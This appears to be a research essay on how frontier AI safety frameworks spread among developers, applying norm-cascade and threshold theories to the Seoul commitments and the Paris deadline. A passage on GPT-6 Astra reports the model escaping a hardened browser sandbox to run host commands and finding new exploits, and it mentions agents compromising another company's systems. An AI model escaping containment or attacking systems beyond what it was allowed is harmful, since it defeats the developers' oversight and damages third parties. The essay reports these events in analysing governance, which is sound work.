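# Tipping points and holdouts in the adoption of frontier AI safety frameworks

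## What safety frameworks are and how norms spread

A safety framework is a document in which an AI company sets out how it will check its most capable models for severe risks, and what it will do if it finds them. The companies that write these documents are called frontier developers because they train general-purpose AI models at or near the most capable level of the day. Anthropic calls its framework a Responsible Scaling Policy, OpenAI a Preparedness Framework, Microsoft a Frontier Governance Framework and xAI a Risk Management Framework.

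METR, a research non-profit that tests AI models for dangerous capabilities, proposed the idea of safety frameworks in 2023. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, published the first one on 19 September 2023 (version 1.0 in the changelog of its *Responsible Scaling Policy*, 2026). OpenAI (2023), the maker of ChatGPT, published a beta version of its framework on 18 December, and Google DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, published its Frontier Safety Framework in May 2024.

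### What a framework contains

Most frameworks are built around capability thresholds, which are levels of ability at which a model could cause severe harm unless the developer adds protection. Each threshold is based on a threat model, an account of how the harm would happen. *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (METR, 2025) compares twelve published frameworks and finds that the most common threat models are help with biological weapons, cyberattacks, and the automation of AI research. Developers also typically say when they will run their tests, how they will protect the model's weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) from theft, who inside the company oversees all this, and under what conditions they would halt.

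OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) counts harm as "severe" if it kills or gravely injures thousands of people, or if the economic damage runs to hundreds of billions of dollars. Most of what people complain about in AI products is far less serious.

Anthropic (2026) describes the underlying logic as "if-then" commitments. A developer cannot know when a dangerous ability will appear, so it promises in advance what it will do if one does.

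In the summer of 2026, OpenAI's model GPT-6 Astra met the "if" condition. A model can reach the company's Critical threshold in cybersecurity by finding unknown flaws in many well-defended real-world systems and building working attacks on them without human help. OpenAI's written plan for that case was to halt further development until it had specified safeguards that would meet a Critical standard.

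To find out whether Astra had reached the threshold, OpenAI first ran a benchmark on writing attacks for known software flaws, and Astra scored 100%. Because those flaws might have been in Astra's training data, OpenAI built a new set from 20 serious flaws that had become public more recently. While working on these, Astra found and used two previously unknown flaws. In expert-led assessments, it also broke out of a hardened web browser and ran commands on the host computer. OpenAI concluded in *Path to Astra* (2026) that the model met the threshold.

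OpenAI had begun adding safeguards before that verdict. On 7 August, when it could not yet rule out the Critical level, it announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it was pausing internal work on Astra that did not meet tightened security rules. It delayed parts of the model's development and release, and trained the model to refuse more hacking requests. In OpenAI's tests with adversarial prompts, Astra refused 91.5% of these requests, compared with 59% for an earlier model. OpenAI also limited the most advanced cyber functions to a small group of testers. It released Astra on 3 September, along with its *Safety overview* (2026).

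Did that amount to the halt in the framework? It depends on when OpenAI had specified good enough safeguards, and OpenAI is the judge of that. The company wrote the threshold, ran the tests and decided that the protections sufficed. It can also change the rules. By 18 August OpenAI was rewriting the framework, as Constantin (2026) reported in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*. (The breach was an earlier incident in which OpenAI's agents compromised another company's systems during a cybersecurity test.)

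### The Seoul commitments

For the first eight months, each framework was one company's own decision. Governments then tried to make the practice widespread. On 21 May 2024, the opening day of the AI Seoul Summit, the British and South Korean governments announced that sixteen companies had agreed to the Frontier AI Safety Commitments, or Seoul commitments for short. AGORA, a public archive of AI governance documents, holds the text as *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024). The first four of the text's eight numbered paragraphs matter most.

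A company that signs agrees to assess the risks of its frontier models before deploying them and, as appropriate, before and during training. It must set thresholds at which a severe risk would be intolerable unless adequately mitigated, explain how it chose them, and give specific examples of situations that would cross them. It must also say how it will keep risks within those thresholds and what it will do when a model reaches one. If it cannot bring the risk below the threshold, it promises "not to develop or deploy a model or system at all."

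The remaining paragraphs deal mostly with accountability and openness. Signatories promise to assign roles and resources to the work and to report publicly on how they carry it out. They may withhold details that would increase risk or reveal sensitive commercial information to a degree out of proportion to the benefit to society. They also promise to explain what part, if any, outsiders play in assessing their models and frameworks.

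The companies were to publish all of this in a safety framework by the next summit, which France hosted in Paris in February 2025. Publication is the easiest promise for outsiders to check, because they can look for the framework on a company's website. The substance is harder to check because each company sets its own thresholds, "with input from trusted actors" such as its home government. Two companies could both meet the commitments as written while having very different ideas of which risks are intolerable.

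| Home country | First sixteen signatories (May 2024) | Joined in February 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| United States | Amazon, Anthropic, Google, IBM, Inflection AI, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI, xAI | Magic, Nvidia |
| China | Zhipu AI | 01.AI, MiniMax |
| South Korea | Naver, Samsung Electronics | |
| United Arab Emirates | G42, Technology Innovation Institute | |
| Canada | Cohere | |
| France | Mistral AI | |

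The later four joined only days before the Paris summit. The UK government's page for the *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024) records an addition to the list on Friday, 7 February 2025. MLex (2025), a regulatory news service, named the newcomers the same day and noted that the summit would begin the following Monday. They brought the total number of signatories to twenty and the number of Chinese signatories from one to three.

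The pledge is explicitly voluntary. It sets no penalty for missing the deadline or publishing a weak framework, and it assigns no outside body to check compliance. A company may change its approach later if it explains the change publicly. Yoshua Bengio, a Turing Award-winning AI researcher, welcomed the commitments in the UK government's press release, *Historic first as companies spanning North America, Asia, Europe and Middle East* (2024), but added that other regulatory measures would "obviously" have to accompany them. In the same release, Ben Garfinkel, director of the Centre for the Governance of AI, a research institute, said he expected the commitments to help create shared standards faster and help the public judge whether individual companies were doing enough. An Amazon executive described the commitments as the culmination of an effort to establish "global norms".

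If those hopes are right, the commitments could work without penalties. Companies would comply because others had, and because falling short would look bad. Political scientists have a theory of how this kind of compliance spreads.

### The life cycle of a norm

The standard account of how norms spread, Finnemore and Sikkink's *International Norm Dynamics and Political Change* (1998), defines a norm as a standard of appropriate behaviour for actors with a given identity. A norm exists when actors think members of their group ought to behave a certain way, and think worse of those that don't. If every frontier developer published a safety framework only because its lawyers found one useful, that would be a common practice but not a norm.

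Nobody can observe a norm directly, so Finnemore and Sikkink look for evidence of it in what people say, such as praise, disapproval and above all excuses. Their example is the American government's explanations of why it had to keep using land mines in South Korea, which would have been unnecessary without an emerging norm against land mines. By the same reasoning, if an AI company misses a deadline and feels obliged to justify itself, its justification is evidence for a norm even though the company broke it. Silence from the company would be evidence against a norm if nobody complained.

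The theory is about states, but Finnemore and Sikkink point out that American legal scholars found much the same dynamics in social norms within a single country, including how Southern gentlemen gave up duelling. They also mention campaigns that targeted corporations directly, such as the one against McDonald's plastic foam sandwich boxes. It seems reasonable to try the theory on AI developers, as long as we check whether each motive it attributes to states has a counterpart in companies.

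Finnemore and Sikkink divide the life of a norm into three stages: emergence, cascade and internalization. Different people drive each stage, for different reasons. The protection of medical staff in war, one of their recurring examples, has been through all three.

A norm emerges when norm entrepreneurs, people with strong ideas about how others should behave, set out to persuade them. The norm of protecting medics began with Henry Dunant, a Genevan banker whose experience at the battle of Solferino in 1859 led him to help found the organization that became the International Committee of the Red Cross. Dunant and his colleagues had to convince commanders who regarded captured doctors as spoils of war that they could spare the doctors and still win. Finnemore and Sikkink attribute norm entrepreneurs' efforts mainly to empathy, altruism and commitment to an idea, though they add that many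 act in what they have come to see as their own interests.

Norm entrepreneurs also need a platform, and a norm usually has to be put into written rules before it spreads widely. Written rules define the norm and what counts as breaking it, and they can specify how its supporters will coordinate disapproval and sanctions. The Seoul commitments did much to define the norm but included almost nothing on coordinating disapproval and sanctions.

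METR and Anthropic fit the role of norm entrepreneurs fairly well. Anthropic says it hoped its policy would start a "race to the top", in which rivals would introduce similar policies and these would become voluntary industry standards or inform laws. It also wanted the policy to force its own growing staff to treat safeguards as a condition of launching a model.

A **cascade** begins when enough actors, including enough of those that matter most, have adopted the norm that their adoption leads others to follow. Finnemore and Sikkink say this tipping point rarely comes before about a third of states have adopted the norm. The norm then spreads mainly through what they call socialization, in which states that have already adopted it, international organizations and networks of campaigners press the remaining states with praise and censure, sometimes backed by material rewards and sanctions.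 After the first Geneva Convention, for example, the Red Cross helped states teach the new rules to their soldiers, and recorded and publicized violations.

States' motives for adopting the norm also change after the tipping point. One motive is legitimacy, because a bad name abroad makes a state less trusted and can weaken its government's standing with its own citizens. States also adopt the norm out of conformity, to show that they belong, and for esteem, since leaders want others to think well of them and want to think well of themselves. A state can act on these motives without having been persuaded by the original argument. Countries rarely adopt a new norm without a strong domestic movement behind it before the tipping point, but they often do afterwards.

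For a company, the nearest counterpart to a domestic movement is probably a group of founders or employees who already care about catastrophic risk. Anthropic had one from the start. In a cascade, companies without such a group would publish safety frameworks because serious AI developers were now expected to. For a company, legitimacy would mean standing with customers, investors and regulators instead of citizens.

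In the final stage, **internalization**, people stop arguing about the norm and follow it more or less automatically. Hardly anyone today debates whether medics should have protection in war. Professions and bureaucracies cause much of this shift, because training teaches people to value certain things without question and repetition turns the rest into habit. An internalized norm is powerful but hard to see, since nobody bothers to defend it. Safety frameworks would have reached this stage if publishing one were as unremarkable as publishing annual accounts.

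Many norms never reach a tipping point. The temperance campaign against alcohol was powerful, and many of its organizers had also worked against slavery or for women's suffrage, but unlike those two campaigns, it failed.

GovAI, in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, counts eleven companies that have adopted a safety framework since Anthropic did, and there are signs that some imitated others. Anthropic says its own policy encouraged OpenAI and Google DeepMind to follow within months, but it is judging its own influence. OpenAI's acknowledgements are better evidence, because a company has less reason to exaggerate its rivals' influence on it. In the 2025 revision of its framework, OpenAI noted that some of its reports paralleled Anthropic's and that Meta's framework had informed its criteria for choosing risks.

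But we can't tell from the number of adopters why they adopted. Twelve companies could publish frameworks because a few committed people persuaded them, because two governments asked them to at a summit, or because a law was coming. Safety frameworks have passed from emergence into a cascade only if companies publish mainly because other companies already have and they would be embarrassed not to.

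## How tipping points are defined and measured

A count of adopters is hard to interpret without an estimate of how many are needed for a cascade. Finnemore and Sikkink tentatively hypothesize that a cascade requires at least roughly a third of states, and that some states matter much more than others.

### A third of the states

Finnemore and Sikkink date the start of the women's suffrage norm's emergence to the Seneca Falls Conference of 1848. By 1930, only twenty countries, roughly a third of those that then existed, had adopted it, but about forty-eight more did so in the next twenty years. They rely on a statistical study by Francisco Ramirez, Yasemin Soysal and Suzanne Shanahan, which found that the reasons for adoption also changed around 1930. Until then, no country had given women the vote without strong pressure from suffrage organizations at home, but afterwards countries did so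 without any such pressure.

These numbers make the change look sharper than it was, because no country adopted women's suffrage in the first four decades after Seneca Falls. If we count from 1890, the first twenty countries took forty years, or one every two years, compared with more than two a year after 1930, which is still a large acceleration. But if twenty states were a third of the total in 1930, there were only about sixty states then, and sixty-eight had adopted suffrage by 1950. Some of the late adopters were probably new countries, which could write equal suffrage into their first constitutions. Part of a cascade can therefore come from newcomers that start with the existing standard.

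The land-mine case was much faster. By May 1997, 60 states, again about a third, supported a ban on anti-personnel mines. Finnemore and Sikkink write that a cascade followed and that 124 states ratified the treaty in December, but the ratification count is wrong. A state signs a treaty to announce that it intends to join, and is bound only once it ratifies. The United Nations' official record, *Convention sur l'interdiction de l'emploi, du stockage, de la production*, lists 123 states that signed in December 1997 and only three that ratified (Canada, Ireland and Mauritius). A history of the negotiations on lagen.nu, a Swedish legal database, gives two more counts from between May and December.

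| Date | What states had done | Number of states |
|---|---|---|
| May 1997 | Supported a ban | 60 |
| June 1997 | Signed a declaration in Brussels calling for treaty talks | 97 |
| September 1997 | Adopted the treaty's text in Oslo | 89 |
| December 1997 | Signed the treaty | 123 |
| End of 1997 | Ratified the treaty | 3 |
| End of 1998 | Ratified the treaty | 58 |
| End of 1999 | Ratified the treaty | 90 |
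| End of 2000 | Ratified the treaty | 109 |

Whether the norm tipped at a third of states depends on what counts as adopting it. If public support is enough, the norm reached a third in May 1997 and had twice as many adopters by December. If only ratification counts, it didn't reach that threshold of 60 states until January 1999, and by then the pace was already falling: 55 states ratified in 1998, 32 in 1999 and 19 in 2000.

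In hindsight, signatures seem a reliable measure of adoption for the 1997 Mine Ban Treaty, because all 133 states that signed it eventually ratified it, although the Marshall Islands took until 2025. Nobody knew in 1997 that they all would, and AI companies' pledges have no such record. Signing the Seoul commitments is roughly like signing a treaty, and publishing a framework is roughly like ratifying one. Anyone looking for a tipping point has to choose one of these acts and count it throughout.

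Finnemore and Sikkink mention another possible yardstick, the number of ratifications a treaty needs before it takes effect. For the mine ban this was forty, or about a fifth of all states. But negotiators pick these numbers, and their choice may reflect compromise more than any theory of how norms spread.

### Critical states

Finnemore and Sikkink call a state critical if the norm's goal is compromised without it, though they say the test varies by issue. A country that neither made nor used land mines wasn't critical to banning them. France and Britain produced mines, so their decision in mid-1997 to support the treaty may well have contributed to the cascade later that year. A state can also be critical because others respect it. Under Nelson Mandela, South Africa's support for the ban influenced other governments, especially in Africa.

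A norm can cascade without the support of every critical state. The United States at first backed a ban on land mines and then refused to support the treaty, but the norm cascaded anyway. This makes the hypothesis hard to test, because a defender can explain a norm that spreads without a powerful country by saying that enough other critical states had joined, and can explain a norm that fails by saying that a critical state was missing. Testing the hypothesis requires naming the critical actors before the outcome is known.

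We can adapt the definition to AI by calling a developer critical if its failure to adopt a safety framework would compromise the purpose of such frameworks. Each country that gives up landmines makes some fields safer, whatever other countries do. But safety frameworks are meant to prevent catastrophes that a single model might cause, and one reckless developer could cause such a catastrophe even if nineteen others are careful. A norm of publishing frameworks could therefore cascade through most of the industry without achieving its purpose.

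Petrova (2019), in *Naming and Praising in Humanitarian Norm Development*, argues that opposition from great powers can help a norm take off. She studied the mine ban and the 2008 convention on cluster munitions, both of which the United States, Russia and China opposed. When campaigners and leading states set out together to create a norm, she says, the cascade starts earlier than the standard theory expects. In her account, governments' desire to lead and campaigners' praise for those that join early matter more at that stage than imitation and the shaming of laggards.

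The Oslo talks suggest one way opposition could help. According to the Acronym Institute, a disarmament research group, African states made up about a third of the countries taking full part, and they insisted on an immediate and unambiguous ban. Any concession to the United States needed a two-thirds majority, and the African states had enough votes to block it. A treaty that needed American support would probably have been vaguer, and Finnemore and Sikkink cite research suggesting that clear, specific norms are more effective than vague ones.

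An AI company could likewise benefit when a larger rival refuses to publish a framework, by presenting itself as the responsible alternative. I expect this motive to fade as the norm spreads, because the fifteenth company to publish would struggle to present itself as a leader. The motive would help explain how a cascade starts, but the last few developers would need another reason to publish.

Norms can also lose ground after a cascade. The mine ban was very successful for many years, nearly halting global production and leading to the destruction of more than 40 million stockpiled mines, according to *Anti-Personnel Landmines Convention*, a page from the UN's disarmament office (UNODA). Then in the summer of 2025, Estonia, Latvia, Lithuania, Finland and Poland gave notice of withdrawal, and Ukraine announced that it was suspending the treaty. The dates come from *Convention on the Prohibition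 of the Use, Stockpiling, Production and Transfer*, an entry in Verdragenbank, the Dutch government's treaty database. Human Rights Watch's *Landmines* (2026) reports that mines killed or injured at least 6,929 people in 2025, the highest total since 2020, and attributes this partly to new use and production.

All six of those countries border Russia, which never joined the treaty. They had accepted that for years, but a holdout's neighbours have the most to lose by keeping a rule that it ignores. No general exodus had followed by May 2026, when Lebanon joined. Still, the case suggests that a holdout can matter little while a norm is spreading and much more later, when keeping to the norm becomes burdensome.

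### Why groups tip

Finnemore and Sikkink present one-third only as a pattern in past cases. They say scholars had no theory of why norms tip and no criteria for predicting where or when they would. The pattern also comes from norms that succeeded. Historians have written much more about women's suffrage than about campaigns that reached a third of the world's countries and then stalled, so we don't know how common those are. Finnemore and Sikkink mention the failed temperance movement but don't say how many countries it reached.

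*Threshold Models of Collective Behavior* (Granovetter, 1978) offers a possible mechanism for tipping points from sociology. It assigns each person a threshold, which is the number or share of others who must act before the benefits of joining them start to exceed the costs for that person. The main example is a crowd that might riot. An instigator has a threshold of zero and will break a window alone. A respectable citizen might wait until 80% of the crowd had joined, because the risk of arrest falls as the riot grows.

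Suppose that a share x of a group has adopted a practice, and let F(x) be the share of the group whose thresholds are no higher than x. Those members are now willing to adopt, so F(x) is the share that will have adopted by the next period. If F(x) is larger than x, adoption grows. It stops growing when F(x) = x, because everyone who is willing to adopt at that level has already done so.

Resting points are where the curve F(x) crosses the diagonal line that marks F(x) equal to x. If the curve crosses from above, the resting point is stable, and small disturbances die out. If it crosses from below, the resting point is unstable and is called the tipping point. With slightly fewer adopters, some of them find that too few others have adopted and drop out, if they can. With slightly more, each new adopter brings in others until adoption reaches the next crossing.

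Suppose twenty AI developers are deciding whether to publish a safety framework. Three will publish even if nobody else does. The fourth will publish once three others have, the fifth once four have, and so on up to the last, which waits for all nineteen others. In Granovetter's notation, their thresholds are 0, 0, 0, 3, 4, 5 and so on to 19. The first three publish, which leads the fourth to publish, then the fifth, and so on until all twenty have frameworks.

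If one company becomes slightly more cautious and its threshold rises from 3 to 4, the first three companies still publish, but adoption stops there because every other company is waiting for at least four to publish.

The average threshold has barely moved, from 9.35 to 9.4, and executives in both groups would probably express the same opinions in interviews. Yet one industry looks united behind safety frameworks, while the other looks as if it has three enthusiasts and no one following them. Granovetter made the same point with a crowd of 100 people whose thresholds run from 0 to 99. All of them riot, but if someone with a threshold of 2 replaces the person with a threshold of 1, only the person with a threshold of 0 riots. He concluded that inferring what individuals want from what a group does is risky.

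In the second group of developers, adoption stalls at three of the twenty companies. If a government persuades any one of the other seventeen to publish a safety framework, the rest follow in turn, so the tipping point is four adopters, or a fifth of the group. The first group had no tipping point because adoption there never stalled. An observer who saw only that all twenty companies had published couldn't tell which kind of group it was.

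Results like this don't require evenly spaced thresholds. Granovetter also modeled a crowd of 100 whose thresholds followed a bell curve with an average of 25. When the thresholds were close together, only a handful of people joined. As he spread them out, the number of rioters rose gradually to about six, then jumped to nearly 100 at a standard deviation of roughly 12.2. He could explain the jump mathematically but not sociologically.

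Cascades can also run backwards. Suppose all twenty companies in the first group have published, and one of the original three withdraws its framework. The most reluctant company, which wanted nineteen others, now has eighteen and withdraws too. Its withdrawal leaves one too few for the next most reluctant company, and so on, until only two companies still have frameworks. In reality, withdrawing a safety policy is embarrassing, so a company probably needs a stronger reason to abandon a framework than to put off writing one.

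### Tipping in the laboratory

Nobody can look up a company's threshold. Researchers have therefore tested the idea on small artificial societies, where they control the incentives themselves.

In *Experimental evidence for tipping points in social convention*, Centola, Becker and colleagues (2018) recruited 194 people online and split them into ten groups of 20 to 30. In each round, group members met in random pairs, looked at a picture of a face, and each typed a name for it. They earned money if the names matched and lost money if they didn't. Nobody could see what the whole group was doing, but every group soon settled on a single name.

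The researchers then sent in confederates, who kept using a different name whatever anyone else did. In five of the groups, the confederates made up at most 21% of the total, and the old name remained dominant every time. On average, only 6% of the ordinary members were using the new name at the end. In the other five groups, the confederates made up between 25% and 31%, and most of the group adopted the new name every time. In one pair of groups, the difference between failure and success was a single person.

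The experiment by Centola and colleagues is good evidence that tipping points exist but weak evidence that they lie at 25%, and the researchers themselves don't expect that figure to be universal. Earlier estimates ranged from 10% to 40%. Pollock, in *Experimental Evidence for Tipping Points in Social Convention*, summarizes a critique by James Özden, who thinks activists have read far too much into the study. Participants had no reason to care what a stranger's face was named, and they earned ten cents for each match, whereas real social change often costs people money. Özden notes that research has put the tipping point at 50% to 65% even for something as simple as choosing a reusable mug over a disposable cup.

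His objection about incentives applies strongly to AI developers. Two people who type different names both lose, but developers with different safety policies don't necessarily lose anything, and the one with the looser policy may well gain.

In *Predicting Social Tipping and Norm Change in Controlled Experiments*, Andreoni, Nikiforakis and Siegenthaler (2020) used a game in which people had both their own preferences and a reason to conform. They divided 1,020 students into 54 societies, nearly all with 20 members. In each round the students met in random pairs and chose blue or green. At first everyone earned more from blue, so blue became the norm. Then, one by one, they began to earn more from green, until everyone would have been better off if the whole society had switched. But when two partners chose different colours, both paid a penalty that grew with the number of people choosing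 the other colour, so the first people to switch paid the most.

The researchers could calculate a tipping threshold for each society from these incentives. If b is the extra reward for choosing the colour you prefer and p is the largest possible penalty, the threshold is 0.5 − 0.5 × b/p. When the reward is 14% of the penalty, 43% of the society must switch before everyone else benefits from following. When the reward is 40% of the penalty, the threshold falls to 30%. The researchers predicted that societies would reach the threshold on their own if it was below about 35%, and that above this level they would have too few instigators to reach it.

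| Condition | Tipping threshold | Societies that switched to green |
|---|---|---|
| Lower penalty | 23% | 5 of 6 |
| Higher reward | 30% | 6 of 6 |
| Baseline | 43% | 0 of 6 |
| Participants set the penalty themselves | 40% on average | 1 of 6 |
| Baseline plus a poll of preferences | 43% | 5 of 6 |
| Baseline plus public information about preferences | 43% | 4 of 6 |
| Baseline in a smaller society | 43% | 3 of 6 |
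| Baseline plus a prize for early movers | 43% | 3 of 6 |
| Baseline plus faster feedback on what others chose | 43% | 1 of 6 |

The model gave the correct result for 23 of the 24 societies in the first four conditions, and for all ten of Centola's groups. I find this fairly impressive because the two experiments used different games.

The other conditions are more useful to anyone who wants to start a cascade. A single poll showing everyone that most others now preferred green changed the outcome in five of six societies, without changing anyone's pay. Rapid feedback on behaviour did little and led to fewer attempts to switch, apparently because potential leaders could see how alone they were. A joint pledge by AI companies might work like the poll by showing each company that the others are willing, while a public tally of who has published a framework might discourage early movers as long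 as the tally is short, as the feedback did. Both comparisons are guesses, though the experiment makes them plausible.

People who switched early tended to be more tolerant of risk and less inclined to conform. Most of them would have earned more if everyone had stuck with blue. That fits Finnemore and Sikkink's description of norm entrepreneurs.

This research does not tell us the tipping point for adopting AI safety frameworks. Andreoni and colleagues could predict tipping because they set b and p themselves. Nobody knows how much a developer gains from having a safety framework, or how much it loses by being the only one without one.

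### From states to companies

Finnemore and Sikkink's pattern describes norms spreading among up to about 190 states, whereas perhaps twenty companies develop frontier AI. A third of each group is about 63 states or seven companies. Each new adopter raises the share by about half a percentage point among states and by five points among companies.

Chance matters more in a population like that. Granovetter imagined a city in which thresholds are spread evenly from 0% to 99%, and asked what happens when a random crowd of 100 gathers. The crowd has a 37% chance of containing no instigator and a 14% chance of containing one instigator but nobody ready to be second. So more than half of these crowds produce at most one rioter, even though they are all drawn from the same city. Whether twenty AI companies include one with the right threshold at each step is also partly luck, and we will observe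 only one such draw.

It also isn't obvious which companies belong in the population. There is no agreed list of frontier developers, as there more or less is for states, and the choice of companies changes the share that has adopted. Four adopters are a third of twelve companies but only a tenth of forty.

Companies don't pay equal attention to each other. Granovetter gives the example of someone who will join a riot once half the crowd has. If 48 out of 100 people are rioting, that person stays out. But if friends count double, and 15 of the person's 20 friends are among the 48, the rioters seem to make up 52.5% of the crowd and the person joins. Similarly, an AI developer may watch two or three close rivals and hardly notice the rest. Frameworks could then spread through one cluster of competitors and never reach another, even if the total number of adopters is high.

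The companies that matter to a cascade may also change while it is under way. States rarely disappear, but AI companies merge, run out of money or stop training frontier models. In the first group of twenty developers, if one of the three instigators leaves the industry before publishing, the remaining two publish and nobody follows. A newcomer could fill a gap in the sequence and allow the cascade to continue, or it could be another holdout.

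Competition may be the biggest difference. The threshold model assumes that adoption becomes more attractive as others adopt, but the reverse could be true for some companies. If frameworks oblige developers to delay risky models, a developer without a framework gains most when all its rivals are waiting. Such a company has no threshold in Granovetter's sense, and praise from its peers is unlikely to persuade it to adopt one. Customers, investors or governments would have to make holding out expensive.

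### Signs of a cascade

Nobody can work out the tipping point for AI developers in advance, so we have to look for the effects a cascade would have.

The most obvious sign that a norm has tipped is that adoption accelerates, as women's suffrage did after 1930. But adoption can also accelerate without a tipping point. If companies each adopted a framework when they were ready, independently of one another, and most became ready at around the same time, the graph would still rise slowly, then quickly, then slowly again. A deadline can also produce a burst of adoption, because everyone who meant to act anyway does so at once. It would be stronger evidence of a tipping point if companies that had never faced the deadline kept adopting after it passed.

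A better sign is adoption by actors under no local pressure. Such adoption persuaded Ramirez and colleagues that something had changed in 1930, and it is hard to explain without some influence from other countries. For an AI developer, local pressure could come from its founders or staff, a home government that asks for a framework, or a law that requires one. If a company under none of these pressures publishes a framework, it was probably responding to its peers. We would also need to check that the company doesn't sell in a foreign market where the law requires a framework, because that law could explain its decision instead.

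Finally, holdouts should begin to explain themselves, as the United States did over its mines in Korea. A company that says its framework is on the way, or that another document does the same job, has accepted that it ought to have one, while a company that calls safety frameworks useless is rejecting the norm. Silence is harder to interpret, since it may only mean that nobody has asked. It therefore helps to look at how holdouts respond when journalists, researchers or governments ask, and whether their answers change as more companies adopt frameworks.

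## From the Seoul pledge to the Paris deadline

METR counts twelve companies that have published a safety framework. Five of them appear to have done so in the week before the Paris summit of 10 and 11 February 2025.

| Company | Document | First published | Before, during or after the summit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Responsible Scaling Policy | 19 September 2023 | Before |
| OpenAI | Preparedness Framework | 18 December 2023 | Before |
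| Google DeepMind | Frontier Safety Framework | 17 May 2024 | Before |
| Magic | AGI Readiness Policy | By 6 July 2024 | Before |
| Naver | AI Safety Framework | Between mid-2024 and early February 2025 | Before |
| Meta | Frontier AI Framework | 3 February 2025 | Before, in the last week |
| G42 | Frontier AI Safety Framework | About 6 February 2025 | Before, in the last week |
| Cohere | Secure AI Frontier Model Framework | February 2025, probably 6–8 February | Before, probably in the last week |
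| Microsoft | Frontier Governance Framework | 8 February 2025 | Before, in the last week |
| Amazon | Frontier Model Safety Framework | About 9 February 2025 | Before, in the last week |
| xAI | Risk Management Framework | Draft in February 2025, final version 20 August 2025 | Draft during, final version after |
| Nvidia | Frontier AI Risk Assessment | By March 2025 | Probably during or after |

Some of these dates are firmer than others. Anthropic (2023) and OpenAI dated their own first versions, and Dragan, King and Dafoe (2024) announced Google DeepMind's in *Introducing the Frontier Safety Framework*. The newsletter Import AI (2024) covered the policy of Magic, a Californian company that wants to automate coding and research, on 6 July 2024, so Magic had published it by then. The dates for Meta and Microsoft come from a March 2026 copy of METR's index of frameworks, which survives as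 Longterm Wiki's *METR's Analysis of Frontier AI Safety Cases (FAISC)*.

The remaining dates have to be inferred. METR's March 2025 comparison of the twelve frameworks links to each company's document, and some of the links contain dates. Cohere's file name ends in "february-2025" and Amazon's in "2-7-final-2-9". G42's link includes a number that, read as a computer time stamp, gives the early morning of 6 February. METR also seems to list the frameworks in order of publication. If it does, Naver published between Magic and Meta, Cohere between G42 and Microsoft, and Nvidia last.

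Four other companies published frameworks in the sixteen months after Anthropic's policy came out, an average of one every four months. Five more did so in a single week, between 3 and 9 February. Google DeepMind also released a new version of its framework on 4 February, according to Semafor's *Google releases new AI safety framework* (2025), so six companies published a new or updated framework that week.

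The share of companies that met the deadline is smaller if we count only those that still had a framework to write. Three of the sixteen original signatories (Anthropic, OpenAI and Google) already had one when they promised to publish one. Of the other thirteen, six (Naver, Meta, G42, Cohere, Microsoft and Amazon) had finished by the time the summit opened, and xAI had a draft. The remaining six had nothing that METR counts as a safety framework, though IBM and Samsung published documents on related subjects.

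Magic and Nvidia did not sign until 7 February. Magic had published its policy seven months earlier, so it was promising something it had already done. Nvidia had three days to meet the deadline, but it had less at stake than most. The current version of its document, *Frontier AI Risk Assessment* (Simkin, Pope and colleagues, 2025), states that Nvidia is not developing frontier models at present.

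### How a deadline bunches publication

Without a deadline, ten hypothetical companies would each finish a framework in a different month, the first in September and the last in June. All ten promise to publish by 10 February. Publishing early earns a company little extra credit and binds it to its commitments sooner, so companies that are ready in the autumn wait. Those that would have needed until March or April hurry, present a rough draft, or miss the date.

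The companies in this example all respond to the same deadline and ignore what the others do. In Granovetter's terms, none of them has a threshold that depends on how many others have acted. Yet a chart of their publications would be flat for months, jump in February and then flatten again, much like the start of a cascade.

The dates from February 2025 fit this account well. Microsoft's publication date was Saturday, 8 February, and the two dates in Amazon's file name were the Friday and Sunday before the summit. Large companies don't normally release policy documents at weekends, and the obvious explanation is that these were due on Monday.

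The frameworks also came out too close together for one to have inspired the next. Amazon published its framework six days after Meta, and a large company can't draft and approve a policy like this in that time. Amazon thanked METR for commenting on the framework during its development, so the work must have started earlier. If Amazon imitated anyone, it was probably the companies that published in 2023 and 2024, whose frameworks had been available for months.

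Amazon itself linked its framework to the Seoul commitments, calling the document consistent with its endorsement of them. A later company paper, *Evaluating the Critical Risks of Amazon's Nova Premier*, concludes that the model is safe to release under "our commitments made at the 2025 Paris AI Safety Summit". (The Paris meeting was called the AI Action Summit.) A company may also have less respectable reasons for publishing that it doesn't mention.

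Peer pressure may still have played a part. The signatories made their promise jointly and publicly, so a company that arrived in Paris without a framework might have expected to stand out. We can't tell from the publication dates alone whether a company feared being the only one without a framework or was simply keeping its word, because either motive would lead it to publish by the deadline.

Summits can also prompt companies to publish frameworks they haven't promised. Google DeepMind's first framework came out four days before governments announced the Seoul commitments. In *DeepMind Frontier Safety Framework*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, a disappointed observer hoped that the company had rushed to publish before Seoul and would share stronger material soon. The observer was guessing, but the second version appeared six days before the Paris summit. A summit gives a company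 an audience of ministers and journalists, which is a reason to publish that week even if no rival does.

### What happened in Paris

By the time of the Paris summit, its hosts had priorities other than the Seoul deadline. According to *Weekly Roundup (February 12, 2025)*, a blog post from that week, the aim was for countries to sign a non-binding statement on inclusive and sustainable AI. Critics called the final statement vague and complained that it ignored existential and national security risks. The United States and Britain did not sign. In the post's view, the real problem was that the United States didn't want to join anything multilateral, and Britain may have disliked the move to a broader range of safety issues.

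No government was clearly responsible for the deadline. Britain and South Korea had announced the pledge, but France was running the meeting at which it fell due. Britain still kept the official list of signatories, and three days before the deadline it added the new ones to its web page for the commitments. The page's log shows no later change, so the government didn't record there which companies had kept the pledge. The British technology ministry did not respond when MLex asked about the additions.

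On the same Friday, the OECD, an organization of mostly rich countries, launched an online tool for developers to report on their safety work. MLex named OpenAI, Microsoft, Amazon, Anthropic and Google among its backers. Companies write their own reports, and the tool serves a different code of conduct, which the G7 countries drew up.

No government appears to have published an assessment of which companies met the Paris deadline. Some officials may have checked in private, because the commitments ask companies to share details with their home governments that are too sensitive to publish. Those officials could then press a company privately, but customers, journalists and rival companies wouldn't learn from a private check who had fallen short, and the theory of norm cascades depends on that exposure.

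### The Seoul Tracker

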